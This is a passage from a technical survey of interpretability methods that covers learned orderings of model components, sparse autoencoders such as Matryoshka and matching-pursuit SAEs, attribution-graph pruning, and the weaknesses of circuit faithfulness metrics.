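If training stops after one step of plain gradient descent, the result is on average a version of integrated gradients. All scores are still zero at that point, so every component has the same share, t = k/N, where N is the number of components. Drawing k at random therefore moves the whole model along a straight path from fully replaced to fully intact. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after this step are proportional to Gᵢ minus the average of all the G's, apart from a small error that shrinks as N grows, where

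Gᵢ = ∫ 6t(1 − t) gᵢ(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

Here gᵢ(t) is the benefit of restoring component i when every component has the share t. Ordinary integrated gradients weights all values of t equally, while the factor 6t(1 − t) gives the most weight to the middle of the path.

From the second step on, the components have different shares, and the method departs from integrated gradients. This departure improved performance in an extra experiment, where Arora and colleagues compared the full method with a version that hardly learns, using steps one-sixtieth the usual size for plain gradient descent. For circuits of whole heads and MLPs, the full method's average CPR on MIB's validation data was 2.06, compared with 1.33 for the version that hardly learns and 1.29 for integrated gradients with 30 points.

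Arora and colleagues reply to the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues by pointing out that their own method is neither complete nor linear. It is not complete because adding 5 to every score lowers c_k by 5 and leaves the shares unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. When the method runs on a single component, that component's share must equal k whatever its score, so the score stays at zero. If the method were linear, every score in an additive model would therefore be zero too.

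This means the theorem doesn't cover the method, but that is a weak defence, because adding 5 to every integrated-gradients score would also break completeness without improving the ordering. The theorem also doesn't imply that incomplete methods succeed. Their other reply, which they consider more important, is that the method follows Bilodeau and colleagues' own advice by optimising the task directly. That is true if the user wants to find components that are enough to produce a behaviour, but not if the user wants to know how the output responds to a small change in the input.

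### Results, and the effect of drawing short prefixes more often

On MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, Matryoshka attribution over edges has an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It leads on every combination of model and task, by 45.9% to 343.0%. Training took 5,000 steps for edges and 500 for whole heads and MLPs. Repeating the training for heads and MLPs with three random seeds gave an average CPR of 2.03 on the public test set, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The results varied more for Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest science questions, with a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

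The leaderboard ranks methods by CPR alone. Compactness, which measures accuracy and gives small circuits more weight, leads to a different ranking. These are averages over the twelve model-task pairs in MIB's validation data, for circuits of edges:

| Ordering of edges | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Matryoshka attribution, all k equally likely | 6.59 | 0.83 |
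| Matryoshka attribution, log-uniform k | 6.29 | 0.92 |
| Log-uniform k, plain gradient descent | 5.89 | 0.94 |

The ordering with the highest CPR has the lowest compactness. Its small circuits favor the right answer less often than those of EAP-IG-inputs, a much simpler method.

The way training draws k is a likely cause, because the lengths drawn most often count most. When all values are equally likely, only about 50 of the 5,000 training steps in GPT-2 small use a k below 1% of the edges. A log-uniform draw makes every doubling of k equally likely, so about 56% of the steps fall in that range. Switching to it raised compactness from 0.83 to 0.92 and lowered CPR by only 5%. For heads and MLPs trained by plain gradient descent, the same switch raised compactness from 0.48 to 0.50 and lowered CPR from 2.00 to 1.84.

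### Ra-NEM for images

Møller and colleagues' method, Ra-NEM, trains orderings of pixels. Matryoshka attribution learns one ordering for a whole task, but objects appear in different places in different photographs, so each photograph needs its own ordering. Ra-NEM leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input and produces an importance map for any photograph.

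During training, the second network gives every pixel a score. The method adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the scores and keeps the k pixels with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing k pixels one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to e^score. A pixel with a score of 2 has an 88% chance of being drawn before a pixel with a score of 0. The noise sometimes brings low-ranked pixels into the prefix, so training also tests whether they would help.

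The method then randomly chooses whether to black out the other pixels, blur them or replace them with random values. The loss falls when the classifier gives its original answer a higher probability. Each pixel is either fully kept or fully replaced, and the gradients come from a smooth approximation. Møller and colleagues suggest that keeping or replacing each input whole would also suit text, where half a word has no clear meaning.

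Computing the whole insertion curve at every step would take far too long, so they average it at n randomly chosen lengths. For a curve whose values range from 0 to 1, their error bound is

P(error > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt² / (1 − (n − 1)/d)),

where d is the number of pixels. Estimating the area to within 0.1 with 95% certainty takes about 185 lengths for an ordinary photograph. Ra-NEM uses six for each photograph, for which the bound guarantees only that the error stays below 0.5 about 90% of the time. Such rough estimates can still work in training because they are right on average and their errors largely cancel over many steps.

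Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others with four classifiers. Their faithfulness score is the insertion area minus the deletion area:

| Method | Average faithfulness | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 12.835 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.092 |

Ra-NEM scored highest on three of the classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map in a single pass and never tests that map on the new photograph. RISE runs the classifier on many masked copies of each photograph, which also makes it slow.

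### JuntaLearner trains by removing components

The training methods above keep a prefix and replace the rest, whereas JuntaLearner, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, replaces a set of attention heads and leaves the rest of the model running. It learns which sets reduce the logit difference most when replaced, so it searches for necessary heads. It can also hold later heads at their normal values so that they don't compensate for the replaced ones.

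JuntaLearner also draws its sets with Gumbel noise, but the sets shrink during training. In GPT-2 small, they go from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and then 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, they start at 142 heads and end at 7. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when the method replaces several heads together, such as a primary head and its backup. Smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be in the same set. Each stage ends when the leading heads stop changing or the stage reaches its step limit.

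The method does not rank heads by their final scores. Its optimiser, Adam, divides each score's update by the recent size of that score's gradients. A head with a large effect on a few steps can therefore end up with the same score as a head with a small effect on every step. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead add up the gradients they recorded during training:

rank score = Σ over steps of the head's rescaled gradient, capped at 3 times its typical size.

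Gradients are several times larger in the early stages, when little is settled, so the rescaling gives each step the same total weight. The cap limits the influence of any single lucky draw. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe both as engineering choices that do not follow from their theory.

Arora and colleagues ran into the same property of Adam. Their method worked well with Adam's default settings for heads and edges but poorly for individual neurons. They fixed this by raising a constant in Adam's formula, which makes the size of the updates depend on the size of the gradients again.

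Patching every head separately takes one run per head per prompt, while JuntaLearner uses a fixed number of steps, sets and prompts, however many heads the model has. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, training JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for separate patching. In the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than separate patching.

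The gains in quality are smaller. Over fifteen model-task pairs, JuntaLearner's default settings averaged a recognition score of 0.65 for necessity and 0.59 for faithfulness, compared with 0.64 and 0.59 for exact patching of single heads. Starting with large sets improved both scores compared with using single heads throughout, so interactions between heads matter during training.

### Does a method win because it trained on the test?

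Matryoshka attribution maximises the logit difference of prefixes with uniformly sampled lengths, which is almost exactly what CPR measures. A high CPR may therefore show little more than that the training worked.

The results of the two methods for attention heads fit this objection. JuntaLearner, which trains by removing heads, had the better necessity score in twelve of the fifteen pairs, while Matryoshka attribution had the better faithfulness score in eight. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained their own method to remove components. Its CPR and compactness fell, but it did better on the removal-based versions of both scores.

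Training on a metric does not guarantee the best score on it, however. Ra-NEM lost to RISE on VGG16. Edge Pruning, an earlier method that learns a mask, can also train on the logit difference, but its average CPR over edges was 2.53, far below 6.59. Testing on new prompts or photographs rules out that a method merely memorised its training examples, but not that it exploits a weakness in the metric.

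Overshoot is one such weakness. In GPT-2 small, Matryoshka attribution over edges has a CPR of 10.59 on the task with Mary and John, so its circuits score on average more than ten times as high as the full model. In the MIB comparison by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, overshoot accounted for most of the method's lead in CPR and made its CMD far worse than JuntaLearner's.

The overshoot comes from the training target rather than from the way the method builds its masks. Arora and colleagues retrained it with other losses on ten tasks, nine of them in Llama 3.1 8B, using whole heads and MLPs:

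| Ordering | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise the logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Trained to match the full model's output probabilities | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Trained to minimise CMD | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.17 | 0.50 |

When training no longer rewards overshoot, CPR falls to about 1 and compactness stays the same, so the short circuits are about as accurate as before. But the method loses its lead over integrated gradients in CPR, and its lead in compactness is only 0.02. For heads and MLPs, most of the apparent advantage of training came from overshoot. The other two losses are better for someone who wants circuits that behave like the model, even though using them would lower the method's place on the leaderboard.

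Transfer between tasks is some evidence that the orderings capture more than the metric. Arora and colleagues took the ranking learned on one task in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on others. Rankings transferred well between several arithmetic tasks, including subtraction, addition and questions about months. The same two attention heads ranked high on these tasks, and earlier work on arithmetic had also identified them. But the test uses the same kind of score and replacement rule, so a weakness in the metric could transfer too.

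Randomisation tests are less informative. Møller and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones and compared Ra-NEM's maps before and after. The rank correlation was 0.051, so the maps clearly depend on the classifier. But Ra-NEM gets its information about the image only from the classifier's activations, and scrambling those would change the maps whether or not the maps were faithful. RISE and integrated gradients also had correlations close to zero, so the test does not favour trained orderings.

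A more demanding test uses neurons that researchers have already identified by other means. Feucht and colleagues had found MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that help to compute answers about sums, months, weekdays and hours. Arora and colleagues checked how highly each method ranked them:

| Method | Average CPR | Average compactness | Ranking of the known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.13 | 0.52 | Above chance |
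| DBM, a learned mask | 3.48 | 0.23 | No better than chance |
| Matryoshka attribution | 5.94 | 0.49 | As good as integrated gradients, or better |

DBM has three times the CPR of integrated gradients but does not find the known neurons, so a high CPR does not show that a method has found the right components. DBM's low compactness is a better sign of this failure. Matryoshka attribution finds the known neurons with the adjusted Adam setting or with plain gradient descent. With Adam's default setting, it ranks them no better than chance, as DBM does.

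## Lists of features learned from activations

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a ranked list of neurons hard to read. Researchers therefore often rank the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. Its encoder turns an activation x into a strength fᵢ for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder gives each feature a fixed direction vᵢ and rebuilds the activation as

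x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_N v_N,

where b is a constant. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most features inactive, with a strength of zero. Since x̂ is only an approximation, even the full list of features may not reproduce what the model does. A full list of heads and MLPs doesn't have this problem.

### One order for the dictionary, or a new one for each input

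The features in a dictionary can be listed in one fixed order for all inputs. A prefix of that list, such as the first 2,000 features, is then a smaller dictionary, and each input uses whichever of those features are active. The active features can also be sorted separately for each input, by strength or by effect on the output. In that case, a prefix is a short description of one input, and the next input may activate none of the same features.

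Suppose three features are active on the name "Lily" in a story, and the model is about to choose between "she" and "he". The numbers are invented:

| Feature | Place in the dictionary | Strength | Effect on the logit of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female words | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Start of a sentence | 40 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| The name Lily | 900 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

The first two features are "female words" and "start of a sentence" when sorted by place, "Lily" and "start of a sentence" when sorted by strength, and "female words" and "Lily" when sorted by effect. Sorting by strength suits rebuilding the activation, and sorting by effect suits explaining the answer.

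Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested ordering features by strength in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained SAEs that keep exactly the k strongest features on each token, then changed the number kept without retraining. The error fell with each added feature until slightly past the k used in training, then rose substantially. Codes with fewer than k features therefore still worked as partial descriptions. Adding an eighth of the error with 4 × k features to the training loss fixed the longer codes but made results slightly worse at k.

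They also found that, with an older type of SAE that penalises large strengths, training with a weak penalty and shortening the code afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a penalty strong enough to give the same number of active features.

### Matching pursuit adds one feature at a time

Sorting by strength can put two similar features next to each other, although the second adds little once the first is in place. Matching pursuit avoids this by choosing each feature according to what the earlier ones have left unexplained. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around this old algorithm:

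1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder r.
2. Find the feature whose direction v matches r best, meaning that the product v·r is largest.
3. Subtract that feature's contribution, (v·r)v, from r.
4. Repeat with the new remainder.

For example, an activation might have the entries 4, 3 and 2. Feature A points along the first entry, C along the third, and B in the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their initial matches are 4 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C, so sorting by match gives B, A, C. Matching pursuit also starts with B, which explains the entries 4 and 3 completely and leaves (0, 0, 2). A's match with this remainder is 0, so C comes second. The squared error falls from 29 to 4 and then to 0.

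If v has length 1, each step lowers the squared error by (v·r)², so another step never makes the reconstruction worse and a user can stop after any step. Costa and colleagues tested several types of SAE on the vision model DINOv2, and only the matching-pursuit SAE's error kept falling as they allowed more active features. In all four vision models they tested, it also explained more of the variance than other SAEs with a similar number of features.

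The method is greedy, so its first two features may not be the best pair. It also ranks features separately for each input, and only by how much they help reconstruct the activation. A feature that explains a large part of the activation may not affect the model's answer.

### Matryoshka SAEs train one order for all inputs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a fixed order. Their SAE must rebuild each activation several times, using longer and longer prefixes of the dictionary:

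loss = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖² for each prefix length m, plus a small extra term.

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. The extra term is standard and helps stop features from becoming permanently inactive. Matryoshka attribution, which came later, applies the same idea to the parts of the model itself.

The main experiment used activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and a dictionary of 65,536 features, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A feature among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, while one among the last 34,816 contributes only to the final one. The shortest prefix must reconstruct the activations for every token by itself, so training fills it with features that are useful on many tokens. A feature for the name "Lily" would rarely help there, but it can go in a later group, which adds to what the general features have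 already reconstructed.

This arrangement counteracts feature absorption, in which a general feature in an ordinary SAE may stop responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate feature covered that name.

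Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for sparsity encourages it to leave a general feature silent on some inputs where that feature applies. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of a female direction and a Lily direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. An SAE can represent this activation with two features, one for each direction, or with a single "Lily" feature that points along the sum, leaving the female feature silent. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second is sparser because it needs only one active feature.

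Nested training makes the second code more expensive. Suppose the shortest prefix contains the female feature but not the Lily feature:

| Code for "Lily" | Error, short prefix | Error, full dictionary | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features active | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the combined "Lily" feature active | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The protection works only if a prefix boundary separates the two features. If both were among the first 2,048, every reconstruction would include both, and the incentive for absorption would remain. For the same reason, the order within each group has no meaning. An SAE with 65,536 features and five fixed prefixes ranks only the five groups, so its first 100 features are an arbitrary sample of the first group.

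Drawing random prefix lengths at every training step, from a distribution that favours short prefixes, can give a finer order. Bussmann and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the fixed one overall, but slightly worse at detecting concepts from single features and removing misleading correlations. They used fixed lengths in the main experiment, partly because random ones may complicate training on several processors.

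### What nesting gains and costs

To measure absorption, Bussmann and colleagues used features for the first letter of a word. They trained a simple classifier on the raw activations to find out where the model stores this letter, and identified the corresponding SAE features. They then checked how often those features failed to respond because a feature for a specific word had taken over. The comparison below is with a standard SAE of the same size, and both have an average of 40 active features per token:

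| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The loss in reconstruction is small for such a large fall in absorption. Training also took about 50% longer with five prefixes. However, nested training showed no clear advantage in chess models with known board features, and it did somewhat worse when many features were active.

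The prefix weights matter here, as they do for performance curves. In a test with three prefixes, Bussmann and colleagues changed the weights from a third each to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, with 0.5 on the full dictionary. This improved the model's predictions from the reconstructed activations but made absorption worse. Using ten prefixes instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions much worse. More emphasis on early features therefore improves the general concepts but worsens the complete reconstruction.

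Another experiment compared each prefix of a 36,864-feature Matryoshka SAE with a separate SAE the same size as the prefix. The separate SAEs explained more of the variance, so requiring a single order makes the shorter dictionaries worse. As intended, most of the features active on an average token came from the early part of the list. The first 2,304 features, a sixteenth of the dictionary, supplied about 22 of the 32.

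### Where nested training still fails

Nobody has a list of a language model's real features, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, some of them correlated and some arranged in hierarchies. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features and tested how well each learned feature detected the true feature closest to it. They measured this with F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

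Matryoshka SAEs scored highest but reached only about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97. The Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed the activations poorly, and did worse when few features could be active, apparently because many features never responded. Adding a loss term for each prefix reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Each concept in the artificial data is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so a violation of that assumption cannot explain the errors.

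Matching-pursuit SAEs, by contrast, reconstructed activations best but detected the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs' reconstruction improved but the features they learned got worse. The SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps to reduce the error.

Costa and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about matching pursuit using a much smaller artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts. Matching pursuit recovered the relations between general and specific concepts, and also those among concepts at the same level unless these concepts overlapped strongly. Matryoshka SAEs kept general and specific concepts apart but distorted the relations among specific concepts of the same kind. The larger test is closer to the crowded activations of a language model, and its SAEs had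 fewer features than there were true features, which is probably also the case for real models.

Nested training may also make specific features easier to lose. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when an SAE does better to describe several related concepts, such as apple and pear, by their shared direction alone. They use "absorption" for this collapse into the general concept, which differs from the gaps described above. Let k specific concepts be active, let α be the length of the part unique to each one, and let λ be the cost of each active feature. Using k specific features costs kλ and leaves no error. Using only the shared feature costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared feature is at least as cheap when

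λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

For three active concepts with α = 1, the threshold is 1.5. If nested training has already put the shared feature in place, adding each specific part increases the penalty by λ and reduces the error by α², so the SAE drops the specific parts once λ exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues describe this lower threshold as a heuristic, although it held in their artificial data. Many current SAEs limit the number of active features instead of penalizing each one, so the formula applies to them only by analogy.

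Features can also remain redundant and differ between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to find a stable core of features. After training a Matryoshka SAE, they rank the features of its shortest prefix by strength times estimated influence on the model's next-token loss. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total, fix the directions the encoder uses to detect those features, and retrain everything else.

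The last two of seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B had 197 selected features in common. This overlap is weaker evidence of stability than agreement between independent runs would be, because the last round started with the features selected in the previous one. SAEs built around these 197 features improved on several benchmark measures.

### Good reconstruction and preserved behaviour

An SAE can explain most of the variance in an activation and still miss a small part that the model depends on. To check for this, researchers replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, run the rest of the model and measure how much its predictions change. In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly worse than standard ones, but the model predicted text about equally well with either when many features were active.

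The scale used for this test can make a result look better than it is. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 kept 98.2% of its performance, on a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%. But it then predicted text only as well as they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

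Both figures can be right because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. If the intact model has a loss of 2, the zeroed model 12 and the model with the SAE 2.18, the SAE recovers 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2%. Yet a rise of 0.18 can make a language model seriously less capable. The faithfulness scores used for circuits have the same weakness when the fully ablated model performs extremely badly.

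### Sparse feature circuits and the error term

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features as the components of circuits. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the running list of numbers for each token in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. To avoid losing whatever the SAEs missed, they wrote each activation as

x = x̂ + ε,

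where the error term ε is the difference between the real activation and its reconstruction. With every feature and error term in place, the model behaves exactly as before. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

Marks and colleagues tested four versions of a verb agreement task, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They estimated the effect of each feature and error term with a form of integrated gradients, kept those with effects above a threshold and replaced the rest with their averages. Lowering the threshold gave larger circuits, which let them plot faithfulness against circuit size. On average, fewer than 100 components recovered most of the behaviour, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. They left the first two layers intact because those layers mainly handle specific words, and the test sentences contained different words.

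Faithfulness varied widely around the average from one sentence type to another. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does", one circuit of 86 components was small enough for the researchers to label every component and describe two routes by which the subject's number reached the verb. But its faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning it reproduced about a fifth of the behaviour.

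The error terms complicate the comparison with neurons because each one counts as a single component, even though it is a list of numbers and can contain information that would otherwise take many features. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested circuits without them. Removing the errors for the attention and MLP outputs did moderate harm, but removing those for the running list severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform.

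The features do better in the reverse test. Removing a few of them from the intact model left it unable to choose the right verb, even with all error terms in place. Removing neurons had the same effect only once several hundred were gone. The features were therefore necessary for the behaviour, and the error terms could not replace them.

Marks and colleagues also used readable features to correct a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but had learned to rely on gender. A person inspected the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. A list of features can therefore be useful for editing a model even if it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour by itself.

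Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons can give circuits about as small as those made of SAE features, which challenges the large gap between features and neurons. Part of the disagreement may come from how the papers use the word "neuron". Marks and colleagues use it for any single number in the activations they studied, while Arora, Wu and colleagues use it for the units inside an MLP, after its nonlinear step.

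Arora and colleagues added both MLP neurons and SAE features to the MIB tasks when they tested Matryoshka attribution on Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each SAE error term separately and treated it as a fixed input, so it did not respond to changes earlier in the model. They measured circuit size as a share of all available components. If a layer has 14,000 neurons and its dictionary has 32,000 features, 1% is 140 neurons or 320 features. A fair comparison of neurons and features at equal size must use counts and show how much of the result depends on the error terms.

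### How Anthropic prunes attribution graphs

An attribution graph ranks features for a single prompt and shows how they affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed these graphs at Anthropic and applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLPs' outputs from sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, they add error terms so that the activations match the original model's exactly, and they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed.

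The nodes of the graph are features, prompt tokens, error terms and possible next tokens. Pruning then works as follows:

1. Take the absolute size of every connection and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1.
2. Multiply these shares along each path to a possible next token, and add up the paths from each node to get its influence.
3. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total.
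4. Do the same for the remaining connections, with a limit of about 98%.

If A is the matrix of scaled connections, the total influence along paths of every length is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. Because the first step ignores signs, a feature that suppresses the answer can rank as high as one that supports it. The default settings usually remove about 90% of the nodes.

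Two scores measure how much the error terms contribute. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the answer back to the prompt tokens without ending at an error term. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight for influential nodes. This is a third technical meaning of "completeness", separate from the requirement that attribution scores add up to a total and from the knockout test for circuits.

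Suppose the answer gets 60% of its input from feature F and 40% from an error term, and F gets half of its input from a prompt token and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The completeness score weights the answer by 1 and F by 0.6, so it is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.6, or about 0.56. Completeness counts each explained step, even if an error term interrupts the path further back.

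This difference matters most for long paths. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had nearly the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. The separate transcoders tend to produce longer chains of features, and error terms can enter at each extra step.

When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. Varying the pruning threshold therefore gives a curve of completeness against size, as in this example for a prompt about an acronym:

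| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes account for most of the score, and the last 99 add only 0.04. Ameisen and colleagues calculate completeness from the connections in the graph, without running the model on the 55 nodes alone, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that those nodes reproduce 70% of the model's behaviour.

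They tested the graphs separately by changing features in the original model. Influence predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the feature's strength or its direct connection to the answer did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. The graph's predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change, but their errors grew considerably in later layers.

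## What a good score for the first components can miss

A high faithfulness score for a short prefix shows that its components can, on average, produce most of a behaviour when everything else is set to replacement values. The intact model may not depend on those components, and the average may include prompts on which they fail completely. Researchers have found such failures in published circuits and in the output of current discovery methods. Some of these failures are reasons to examine more of the model than the prefix, but others would affect a complete list of components just as much.

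### Removing a circuit that works by itself

Wang and colleagues ran the completeness test described in the first section with three ways of choosing K, the set of heads to knock out of both the circuit and the model. When K was a random set or a whole class of heads, such as all the name movers, the circuit and the model differed only slightly, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when they built K one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most, they found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, compared with a logit difference of only 3.56 in the intact model.

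The search found similarly large gaps in this circuit and in the simpler one, which has about half as many heads, so it also weakened the case for preferring this circuit. A circuit can therefore look complete until someone searches hard for a counterexample.

A circuit that fails the test can still be useful. The circuit implies that the model finds the answer by detecting which name appears twice, so Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the other name would confuse it. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but they predicted it correctly from an incomplete explanation.

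Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure necessity at every prefix length with a score they call kill:

kill(k) = (Y(intact) − Y(top k heads replaced)) / (Y(intact) − Y(all heads replaced)),

where Y is the average logit difference. This equals 1 minus the completeness score for removing a whole circuit at once, so the five heads in the invented example from the first section score 0.5 on both.

A high kill score may mean only that the heads are important for everything the model does. A second score, net, therefore subtracts the damage to other tasks:

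net(k) = min(1, kill(k)) − average of max(0, kill on another task with the same k heads).

Suppose removing the five heads gives kill scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2 on three other tasks. The negative score counts as zero, so an improvement on one task cannot offset damage to another. The average is 0.2, and net is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

The table gives circuit recognition scores, which emphasise short prefixes, for attention heads on fifteen model-task pairs. "Worst" is the lowest score on any pair.

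| Ordering | Faithfulness, mean / worst | Kill, mean / worst | Net, mean / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.59 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.21 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.37 | 0.47 / 0.12 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.24 | 0.36 / −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed order | 0.48 / 0.07 | 0.51 / −0.03 | 0.29 / −0.10 |

Matryoshka attribution has the best worst-case faithfulness of the methods tested, but its worst net score is slightly negative. In that case, removing its top heads damaged the other tasks about as much as the one it was trained on. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG similarly matches the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score is negative on three because it ranks many of the same heads near the top for different tasks.

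Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the methods' different training objectives. A low net score matters little to someone who only wants to know which heads can produce a behaviour. A head that detects repeated words may contribute to several tasks, and an accurate explanation has to include it even though doing so lowers the ordering's net score. The score also depends on which other tasks the researchers test. It is most useful to someone who wants to disable one behaviour without affecting the rest of the model.

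A second curve for the same prefixes addresses this by showing how well the model still performs without them. Scoring the complete list would not help, because its faithfulness and kill are both 1 regardless of order.

### Choosing the worse of two circuits

Faithfulness can also favour the wrong circuit when two candidates are equally large. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on four tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits by hand: the tasks with names and years, completing Python documentation, and forming acronyms. They ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and made every circuit the same size as the hand-made one. They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method and task on two measures:

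- F is the closeness of the circuit's output probabilities to the model's on 100 prompts, measured by KL divergence. This is the faithfulness score under test.
- Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the model's, with resampled activations as replacements. For the task with years, it is the share of acceptable years instead.

A pair counts as misranked if F ranks the circuit with the lower Q above the other. Edge-SP, the last method in the table, learns a mask over the edges.

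| Discovery method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, means | Misranked, zeros | Average loss in Q, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The percentages include tied pairs in the total, so choosing by coin flip would misrank at most half of the pairs. EAP-IG's circuits misrank close to half when the replacement values are means. On ten partly artificial models with known mechanisms, the misranking rates were lower with resampled values, at 2.5% to 16.2%, but ACDC's rate reached 51.9% with zeros.

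The failure also occurs without a discovery method. Geng and colleagues made circuits by replacing parts of the known ones with other parts of the model. On the task with years, F misranked 53.4% of pairs of these edited circuits under zero ablation, and the circuit it ranked higher had a Q about 26 points lower on average. In one of the partly artificial models, edited circuits had a higher F than the known mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons.

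Geng and colleagues blame the replacement values, which give the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. A circuit may score well because it tolerates those inputs, not because it works the way the model does. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals, leaving both circuits unchanged. In 96 cases they found a restoration that reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically the outside inputs to a single component.

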